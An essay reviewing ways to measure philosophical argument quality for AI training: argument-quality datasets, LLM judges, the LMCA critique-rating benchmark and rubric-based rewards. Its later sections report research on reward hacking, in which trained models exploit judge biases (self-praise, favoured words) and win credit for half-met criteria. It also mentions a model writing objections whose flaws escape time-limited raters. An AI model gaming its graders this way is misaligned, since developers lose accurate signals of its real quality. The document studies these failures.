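In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect others to think so too. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. This works because the minority knows something that the majority doesn't, but in Newcomb's problem both sides know the same facts and have heard each other's arguments.

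Philosophers have already supplied both kinds of data. Alongside its 2009 survey of philosophers' own views, PhilPapers ran a Metasurvey in which 727 people predicted the results. Bourget and Chalmers concluded in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about their colleagues' views. A philosophical position could therefore be surprisingly popular just because philosophers misjudge what their colleagues think.

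## How computational linguistics measures the quality of arguments

Another option is to score the argument without judging its conclusion. Computational linguists have collected ratings of arguments for about a decade, mainly to build tools that find arguments online or help people write better ones. Some of their datasets contain more than 30,000 arguments, which is enough to train a reward model.

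### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument going back to Aristotle and reduced them to three main qualities, which most of the field now uses. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for drawing it. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief; the paper uses this test instead of truth because truth is often unclear. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience, and reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept.

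The table gives one plausible set of scores, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), for a short argument about Newcomb's problem: "Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Whatever it holds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. So you should take both."

| Quality | Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Acceptable premises | 3 | Both follow from the description of the case |
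| | Relevant premises | 3 | Both bear on what the agent stands to gain |
| | Sufficient premises | 1 or 3 | One-boxers deny that the conclusion follows |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | 2 | Nothing suggests special knowledge |
| | Emotional appeal | 2 | The author doesn't attempt any |
| | Clarity | 3 | Short and unambiguous |
| | Appropriate style | 3 | As plain as the question |
| | Arrangement | 3 | Reasons first, conclusion last |
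| Reasonableness | Acceptable to the audience | 3 | Both sides take the argument seriously |
| | Helps to resolve the issue | 2 | Gives one side's main reason, which the other side knows |
| | Answers expected objections | 1 | Ignores the argument from expected value |

The problem is sufficiency, in the third row. An argument is sufficient if its premises make it rational to draw the conclusion. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the premises do this, so a rater can apply the definition carefully and still end up grading the conclusion.

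An argument can have one of the three qualities without the others. Someone might reply: "Picture two neighbours going home after the game. The clever one has $1,000, and the one who trusted the predictor is a millionaire. Which would you rather be?" This may persuade more people than the first argument does. But two-boxers already grant that one-boxers leave richer, so the reply isn't cogent without some defence of the step from "richer" to "rational", and it does nothing to resolve the dispute. A third person might point out that the two sides agree about the money and should first settle whether a rational choice is the one with the best effects or the one that is the best news. That would advance the discussion without persuading anyone to take either option.

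In practice, raters seldom separate these qualities neatly. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 texts from online debates. An expert's scores for cogency correlated at 0.81 with the same expert's scores for effectiveness. But even the two experts who agreed most on cogency reached only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These statistics aren't strictly comparable, but an expert's cogency score seems to predict that expert's other scores better than it predicts a colleague's cogency score. This may be because people who reason well also write well, or because the experts formed one general impression of each text and recorded it several times.

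Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the criterion. If three people picked scores at random from a three-point scale, at least two would match 78% of the time, so the experts' agreement is less impressive than it looks.

### Crowds and debate judges

The field's early large datasets came from crowd workers comparing pairs of arguments. In 2016, Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych published 16,000 pairs in which workers had chosen the argument they found more convincing. Wachsmuth and colleagues object that such choices reflect rhetorical effectiveness. A later dataset, Webis-ArgQuality-20, has separate comparisons for logic, rhetoric and dialectic, with 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments. The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, then turns the comparisons into a score for each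 argument.

IBM, which built a debating system called Project Debater, had people rate arguments one at a time. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, each between 35 and 210 characters long. Ten people read each argument and said whether, regardless of their own opinion on the topic, they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech. Their average agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters understood the texts, since their agreement about which side an argument was on was 0.83.

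Averaging across raters makes the scores more stable. When the researchers split the ten raters into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42, which implies that the scores from all ten would correlate at about 0.59 with those from another ten. But a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. "Racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" received the highest possible score as an argument for ending racial profiling, though it depends mostly on the word "unfairly", which anyone who defends profiling would dispute. An argument for subsidising student loans scored 0.05 out of 1, and it contained a misspelt word and a garbled phrase. An earlier IBM paper, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), had predicted that asking about speeches would favour efficient phrasing and penalise typos.

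Gretz and colleagues also gave more weight to raters who tended to agree with the others, which is a sensible way to reduce the influence of people who click at random. In philosophy, though, it would also reduce the influence of a rater who was alone in noticing a flaw, and a model trained on the scores would learn what the group already admired.

Competitive debating offers longer arguments and more experienced judges. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 256 speeches from 32 tournament debates, with the official scores. Each speech lasts about seven minutes, and teams have 15 minutes to prepare without internet access. Judges are supposed to think like "ordinary intelligent voters" and to discount specialist concepts that a speaker hasn't explained. Tournaments assign the sides, so a judge can't treat a speaker's position as a sign of good or bad judgment. This is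 an advantage over essays whose authors chose what to defend. But the format rewards quick thinking, and a good philosophical argument usually takes more than 15 minutes to prepare.

Tiwari and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to predict the judges' scores. The models came within five points about 70% of the time. But the official scores had a standard deviation of only 2.69. If they were roughly normally distributed, guessing the average for every speech would have come within five points about 94% of the time. The models evidently used the scale differently from the judges, so this result is a poor measure of whether they could tell a good speech from a bad one.

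### Language models as assessors

In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models repeat all the comparisons in Webis-ArgQuality-20, choosing either argument or calling a tie. The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, matched the crowd worker's answer 53% of the time, compared with 47% for always giving the most common answer. The rankings built from its choices and from the workers' choices correlated at about 0.47. They also report agreement of 0.49 on Cohen's κ. Random guessing should score about 0 on this measure but scored 0.29 in their results, so the percentages are more reliable.

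Llama's ranking correlated at about 0.83 with the ranking from a Qwen model of similar size, far more closely than either did with the human ranking. Models also rarely changed their answers when asked again. A developer who checked one model's scores against another's would therefore have overestimated how well they matched people's judgments, as happened with the labels in Mao's astronomy study. Two of the other models mostly chose whichever argument came second.

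It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the models. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, as Ocampo and colleagues note, so nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. If two workers would agree only 55% of the time, a model that matches one of them 53% of the time is doing about as well as a person. The models are also much weaker than today's best.

Legal experts don't seem to provide a much firmer standard. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had two expert annotators read 180 pairs of model-written legal arguments, each pair supporting the same side of a case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, when about 50% would be expected by chance. Both experts and the models that played the judge rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall. But the judge models consistently found GPT-4o's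 arguments the least persuasive, and neither expert did. The models were apparently responding to something that the experts didn't consider important. If a developer used such a judge as a reward model, training would produce more of it.

### What goes wrong in philosophy

Crowd raters' preferences reflect both how good an argument is and whether they agree with it. IBM told its raters to ignore their own opinions, but they may not have managed to, and most datasets lack the information needed to check. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer et al., 2025) reviewed 103 datasets and found that only five reported the raters' own stance on the issues, while 45 gave no information about the raters at all.

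Romberg and colleagues conclude that argument quality has no single correct rating, and they want datasets to keep each person's scores instead of merging them. Keeping the scores is clearly right, since it lets a developer compare how one-boxers and two-boxers rate arguments about Newcomb's problem. The claim that there is no single correct rating is less convincing for some criteria. Two readers may reasonably differ about how much an objection matters, but if one of them has overlooked a contradiction, the other's rating is better.

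Short arguments leave out too much. *Contextualizing Argument Quality Assessment with Relevant Knowledge* (2023) cites earlier work which found that readers need an argument's implicit background knowledge to understand its quality. The argument for taking both boxes, at 136 characters, would fit within IBM's limit, but with no room to answer the argument from expected value. Cooper and colleagues call the arguments in IBM's datasets "relatively shallow", and suggest that researchers may have fitted them to what AI could handle at the time. Even the longer texts that Wachsmuth's group used rarely answer expected objections well. Of the 304 texts that all three experts considered argumentative, 231 received the lowest score for this and only one received the highest. A reward model trained on such texts would have almost no good examples of answering objections, which philosophers spend much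 of their time doing.

The most serious problem is that these measures use acceptability as a proxy for truth. Suppose someone in 1800 argued that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, because the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. The argument assumes, without saying so, that a collection always has more members than any part of it. Most readers would have found that obvious and scored the argument highly. Later in the century, Georg Cantor used a different standard, by which two collections are equally large if their members can be paired off exactly. Each whole number pairs with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on), so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Mathematicians now accept this, but some of Cantor's eminent contemporaries fiercely opposed his work on infinity, and a panel of them might well have preferred the older argument.

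Whether "as many" should mean pairing off remains a conceptual question. But the example shows how raters can reward a valid argument with a false premise that everyone accepts, and penalise a better argument because it sounds strange. Adding more raters who accept the same premise wouldn't help.

### Relevance, missing premises and fallacies

Some of the criteria transfer better than an overall score. To judge relevance, a rater asks whether a premise would support the conclusion if it were true, and people on opposite sides can often agree about that. Wachsmuth's experts agreed on relevance slightly more than on any other sub-criterion, at 0.47. Cooper and colleagues point out that some questions in the American law school admission test, which have answer keys, test a related skill by asking which statement an argument assumes, or which would refute it if true. The topics are usually far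 from philosophy, but the same format would work for arguments about free will or personal identity.

Researchers can also test whether a model can find a missing premise. For *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues built 112,212 multiple-choice questions from essays, political debates and other real texts. Each question hides one or two parts of a diagram that links a text's premises to its conclusions, and the model must choose the missing parts from among others in the same text. Because the wrong options are on the same subject, a model can't eliminate them just by looking for familiar words.

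A question about Newcomb's problem might give the premise that the contents of the box are already fixed and the conclusion that one should take both boxes. The missing premise is that a rational choice is the one with the best effects. A model that finds this premise has identified what the two sides disagree about, and it gets the same mark whichever side it favours. However, the answer key contains only premises that somebody wrote down. The most damaging premises in philosophy are often ones the author never thought to state, and several different premises may fill the same gap. Philosophers would have to write questions about such premises by hand and decide which answers to accept.

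Fallacy detection looks for known errors of reasoning. In a typical dataset, each passage has a label naming its fallacy, such as circular reasoning, and a model is scored on whether it gives the same label. Some fallacies are easy to check. For example, "Every event has a cause, so something is the cause of every event" has the same form as "everyone has a mother, so someone is everyone's mother", so a rater can see the mistake without having a view on whether the universe had a first cause.

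Other labels require more judgment. An appeal to authority is reasonable when the authority is an expert on the question. Philosophers also dispute charges of circularity, because the premises of any valid argument already guarantee its conclusion. When members of Romberg's team independently classified a sample of the datasets, fallacies were a clear source of disagreement, because an error in reasoning can affect any of the qualities.

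If a developer rewards a model for every fallacy it names correctly and doesn't penalise false alarms, the model will learn to call every argument fallacious. The training set therefore needs sound arguments that resemble the fallacious ones, such as an appeal to a real expert beside an appeal to a celebrity. The model should also have to identify the step that fails and explain why, because it is easy to call any argument one dislikes "circular". Correctly identifying a fallacy doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true, since people often give bad arguments for true claims.

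## Expert ratings of objections instead of conclusions

Most good objections in philosophy deny a premise or describe a case the author didn't think of, rather than name a standard fallacy. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), to include objections of every kind. Each item contains a position text, which states or argues for a claim, and a critique, which tries to refute it. Experts rate the critique, not the position.

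### Why rate the objection

LMCA is based on the idea that people can agree about how good an objection is while disagreeing about the claim it attacks. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could reply that the theory clashes with our judgments about trolley cases, or that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. Both replies are sensible if Alice has dealt with neither. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, but it relies on intuitions that Alice may not share, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute. If Alice said at the start that the theory covers only finite cases, the infinity objection hardly matters. A utilitarian could accept all of these assessments.

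Cooper and colleagues rate critiques of particular texts because the assessments depend on what Alice wrote. People disagree about whether trolley cases refute utilitarianism nearly as much as they disagree about utilitarianism itself, but whether the cases weaken the argument in a paragraph that never mentions them is a much narrower question.

As evidence, they point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This suggests that philosophers agree about which objections deserve an answer. It is weaker evidence that they agree about how much an objection weakens its target, which is what a rater has to decide.

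### The rubric and Aunt Dahlia

Raters follow a rubric, a written list of scoring dimensions with a stated meaning for each score. Every score runs from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
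| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality × strength |

Centrality times strength estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means that someone who fully believed the position should drop to 75% confidence. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X lowers this by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about a third.

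One position text attacks the is–ought gap, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. Its argument has two premises that look purely descriptive. The belief premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the truth premise is that all her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the belief premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because you can report someone's belief about an obligation without implying that the obligation exists. A better critique is that the truth premise contains the "ought", because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

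| Critique | Rated by | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ought" is in the belief premise | Three experts | 1.00 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.00–0.05 |
| "Ought" is in the belief premise | Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "Ought" is in the truth premise | Three experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, noted in its reasoning that the belief premise only describes a belief. It still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called the critique devastating. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. The bad critique also resembles a correct diagnosis of many other arguments, so a judge that relies on familiarity will tend to overrate it.

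Several of the rubric's rules are meant to limit the effect of persuasiveness and fashion on scores. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false", adds nothing to a critique's strength. Raters must imagine that they are seeing an objection for the first time, so that they don't mark it down for being familiar. When a position text has two equally plausible readings, a critique that refutes only one of them scores very low. But when a critique claims that something is intuitive, raters combine their own reaction with a guess about the average person's, so popular opinion can still affect the score.

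### Scoring a model's ratings

The main measure in the 2025 paper is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares how a model and an expert rank critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert gives two critiques overall scores r₁ and r₂, with r₁ higher. The model's loss is 0 if it also rates the first critique higher, r₁ − r₂ if it rates the second higher, and half that difference if it rates them equally. The error averages these losses over all pairs for a position, then over positions.

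As an illustration, the table includes an invented critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, "Nobody's beliefs are all true." This denies the truth premise, but it does little damage because the argument only needs its premises to be descriptive and its conclusion to follow from them. The expert score for this critique is invented, as are the model's scores for it and for the good critique. The other scores are Emery Cooper's and Opus 4's.

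| Critique | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Ought" is in the truth premise | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Nobody's beliefs are all true | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "Ought" is in the belief premise | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The model orders two of the three pairs correctly. It reverses the last two critiques, whose expert scores differ by 0.10, so its error is 0.10/3, or about 0.03. Tossing a coin for each pair would give an average error of 0.33. By this measure the model looks excellent, even though it gave 0.90 to a worthless critique. If it had given the good critique 0.85 instead of 0.95, it would also have reversed the pair with a gap of 1.00, and its error would have been 0.37.

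Cooper and colleagues ignored absolute scores because only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a judge that gave every critique the average overall score. Most critiques in the dataset are weak, and that average is a little above 0.3. They also report a second measure, the weighted average gap between a model's scores and an expert's. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, centrality times strength 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue 0.05 each. For critiques that the expert finds very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. On this measure, Opus 4's rating of the bad critique is 0.73 away from Cooper's.

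### How closely the experts agreed

To test the ratings, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth person rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They worked without seeing one another's scores, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique, not because others disagreed.

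| Ratings | Average gap from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual experts before discussion | 0.081–0.127 |
| Individual experts after discussion | 0.058–0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The average includes each expert's own final ratings, which makes the experts look closer together than they were. Comparing each expert with the average of the others would increase the final gaps by roughly a fifth to a third, but the gaps would still be well below GPT-5's.

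The experts may have converged partly to be agreeable. However, Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, which reduced her gap from the group's eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of that drop is automatic, since her own ratings count toward the average. She could also consult ratings from the best models, though these seemed to help much less than looking again. Even so, the drop suggests that many of the early disagreements were oversights.

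Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. After discussion, nearly all of these disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters closely agreed about a critique's strength even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, as one would expect from the idea behind LMCA.

Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the experts kept finding each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about a critique of a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The experts' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found this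 comparison.

The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken the objection into account.

Raters also found strength hard to score between about 0.2 and 0.8. When their scores in that range differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference. The ratings are therefore more useful for separating good objections from bad ones than for ranking respectable objections against each other, which is often the harder part of philosophy.

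### How well models did

In the 2025 results, stronger general models were mostly better judges. GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. When each comparison is weighted by the gap between the expert's ratings, random ratings get about half wrong, GPT-5 about 23%, and GPT-4o, an older model, about 42%.

Letting models reason for longer barely helped. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are small compared with the margins of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

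The standard prompt already asked every model to think step by step, so the experiment compared more reasoning with less. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which mainly studies a small model fine-tuned on LMCA's ratings, compares reasoning with answering immediately. Reasoning reduced the error of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.065 to 0.050. Some reasoning therefore helps this model, but the result doesn't show whether extended reasoning has become more useful since 2025.

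### The larger dataset and the index

The dataset has grown since the 2025 paper, and its makers now use a different score.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques rated by Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |
| Main score | Ranking error (lower is better) | Correlation with experts × 100 (higher is better) |

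Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the new score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high wouldn't lower a model's score. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. A correlation of 0.85 implies that noise accounts for roughly 28% of the variation in the ratings. The estimate is based on disagreement between the experts, so it doesn't account for mistakes they all share.

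LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, and DTBench, the set of 407 decision-theory questions, make up 20% each. These two have ceilings of about 100 and LMCA has a ceiling of 85, so the index has a ceiling of about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100).

Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August 2026, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Leading models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 even though it was Anthropic's best model on many other tests, so the index doesn't simply reproduce other rankings.

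The index measures how well models judge critiques, not how well they write them. LMCA can also be used to test writing, by having one model write a new critique and another rate it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same text. Its makers hope to add this measure.

They also hope that measuring conceptual reasoning will help people improve it and so reduce AI risks. But williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that current systems are safe largely because they are weak at it.

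Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, because researchers have to request access to the dataset. For an early release, described in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the makers were willing to share about 500 of more than 1,000 critiques, usually with people they knew or could easily vet. Restricting access helps keep the ratings out of models' training data, but independent checks would be especially useful because two of the index's six authors work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first.

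### Checking for side effects of training

A developer can also use LMCA to check whether training a model for another purpose has damaged its judgment. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid gambling with their own resources. The hope is that a cautious AI with bad goals would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than risk rebelling. The researchers wrote twelve descriptions of a cautious character and trained a separate copy of each model to fit each description.

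They then had two of the models rate 747 critiques written by people, and measured the average gap between the models' ratings and an expert's. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on an unrelated character who helps run a small-town mineral museum.

| Model | Before training (95% interval) | Twelve cautious versions | Museum character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.355 (0.339–0.372) | 0.341–0.357 | 0.378 |
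| Gemma-4-31B | 0.318 (0.301–0.335) | 0.310–0.324 | 0.347 |

All the cautious versions stayed within the original model's margin of error. The museum character made both models worse, which suggests that the test can detect some damage. But neither model was a good judge to begin with, and a stronger model might have more ability to lose. Dhoot and colleagues wrote their own rating prompt, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the 2025 paper.

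### Whose judgment the ratings record

Cooper rated almost every critique. This keeps the standard consistent, but a model that scores well has mainly shown that it can predict one person's judgments. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated for the 2025 paper, his ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 between GPT-5 and Cooper. Cooper's judgments therefore reflect more than personal opinion, though the two experts still differed by about two-thirds as much as GPT-5 and Cooper did.

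Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it misses mistakes the models also made, so the corrections make the models look slightly better than they are. The dataset keeps the original ratings, so researchers with access could measure the effect.

The other raters aren't very independent of Cooper. Four of the six raters wrote the 2025 paper, and the other two appear in its acknowledgments. Cooper and colleagues concede that different raters might have produced different results. One of their position texts, for example, argues that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this text appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. These views are intuitive to many people but face well-known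 objections, and the raters disagreed about how much those objections should count. Raters who all considered the objections decisive might all give the critique a low score, and their agreement could be mistaken for reliability.

Even the Aunt Dahlia ratings may hide a dispute. All three experts scored the critique of the truth premise 1.00 for strength. A defender could reply that "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" has no moral consequences unless she has moral beliefs, so it isn't a moral claim on its own. The reply may fail, but it deserves an answer, and readers can't tell that from the unanimous score. A good test would be to have Kantians and philosophers trained in other traditions rate the 52 shared critiques without discussion. If they agreed with Cooper about as closely as her colleagues initially did, the raters' common background would matter much less.

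A model could also appear to judge critiques well by recognising whether a person or a model wrote them. Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and a disproportionate number of those were weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. Untrained models may instead overrate critiques written by models. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a Qwen model gave a rating of at least 0.9 to 29% of the very weak critiques written by models, compared with 10% of the equally weak ones written by people. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers deliberately included some critiques that had fooled other models. Training on the ratings could correct this bias, but it could also teach a model to give low ratings to machine-written critiques regardless of their arguments.

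### From objections to conclusions

Cooper and colleagues also assume that rating arguments well helps people reach better conclusions, since people normally use arguments to decide what to believe about philosophical questions. That is true, but individual ratings don't show how objections combine. If two critiques would each halve confidence in a position, together they leave a quarter of the original confidence when they are independent, but half when they make the same point in different words.

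Refuting an argument doesn't refute its conclusion. Spencer and Wells, for example, reject the standard argument for two-boxing but still defend two-boxing. A rater could correctly score the best objections to one-boxing and two-boxing and be no closer to knowing which is rational. If a position rests entirely on a contested claim and the critique just rejects that claim, the rater has to take a side on the claim to score the critique.

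Researchers could test the assumption on puzzles that have known answers but mislead most people, such as the Monty Hall problem. Some readers would see the objections that a judge model rated highest, and others would see objections chosen at random. If the first group reached the right answer more often, choosing objections by their ratings would have helped, at least on questions with known answers.

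Training a model to write highly rated critiques creates a further problem, because a sound position may have no good critique. If the model is rewarded only for objecting, it will object anyway, and the easiest way to score well may be to write an objection whose flaw takes longer to notice than the five to fifteen minutes a rater typically spends on a short text. The developer should therefore include positions that experts have tried and failed to refute, and reward the model for saying that it has no serious objection to them.

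## Rubrics and language models as graders

An expert needs five to fifteen minutes to rate a short critique, so experts can't rate the hundreds of thousands of answers a model may write during training. A language model can apply a rubric in seconds. Since 2025, developers have used language models that grade with rubrics to train other models in medicine, science and other fields where many questions have no automatic check.

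### How a rubric becomes a reward

LMCA's rubric uses the same dimensions for every critique, but most rubric-based training uses a separate checklist for each question. A person or a model writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. The judge model then marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of common mistakes 0.9. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric and two invented essays that defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

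| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the payoffs correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Draws a conclusion that follows from its premises | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Attributes no view to someone who rejects it | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the argument from expected value | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Gives an original example | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.74 | 0.74 |

During training, the model writes a group of answers to the same question (16 in this study), and the training procedure makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The procedure would not favor essay B, even though essay A's argument is invalid. The developer could give validity more weight, but would have to anticipate every such trade-off.

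Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, perhaps because a judge can treat one bad step as ruining an answer. But the developer can no longer see how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Results in medicine and science

The same study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and compared the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

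| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating of how the answer compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and they helped more when the model writing them was given a good answer. In philosophy, a reference answer can bias the rubric towards a position. A rubric based on an essay defending two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would probably favour essays that reach the same conclusion. A developer could instead start from several good essays with opposing conclusions and keep only the criteria that all of them could meet.

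GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and graded the main results, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that it scores highly. That can't fully explain the results, because rubric training also beat training on a judge's overall rating by up to 7% in relative terms on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studis how much of the improvement from rubrics is real. The researchers trained models using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked the judge's decisions with a panel of three leading models. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

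| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges often gave credit to answers that met only half of a criterion, or that discussed the right topic without making the required claim. A judge grading philosophy might similarly credit an essay for "stating and answering the strongest objection" when it only states the objection.

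The rubrics were also flawed, so better judges didn't fully solve the problem. In the medical experiment with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had raised completeness by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

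About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. In philosophy, a rubric's author can require a definition, an objection and a reply, but can't foresee every place where a word might change its meaning.

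In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. Without this change, a model's science score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak. With it, the score still fell 18.0 or 16.4 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training starts, which should help with defects that people can find in advance.

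### Biases of judge models

Judge models also favor features that no rubric mentions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of judges that rewarded length, self-praise or a flattering tone. To find out how quickly a model discovers such a bias, the researchers introduced one. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature.

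On an instruction-following dataset, the model began to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116 of training, a bonus for a particular format at about step 301, and a bonus for praising its own answer at about step 478. It found features sooner when they already tended to accompany good answers. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was less common in successful answers. In two of the eight set-ups, the model never exploited the bonus.

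This pattern is worrying for philosophy because defining terms, discussing objections and admitting uncertainty tend to accompany careful thought, and a model would probably learn early to do these things without thinking carefully.

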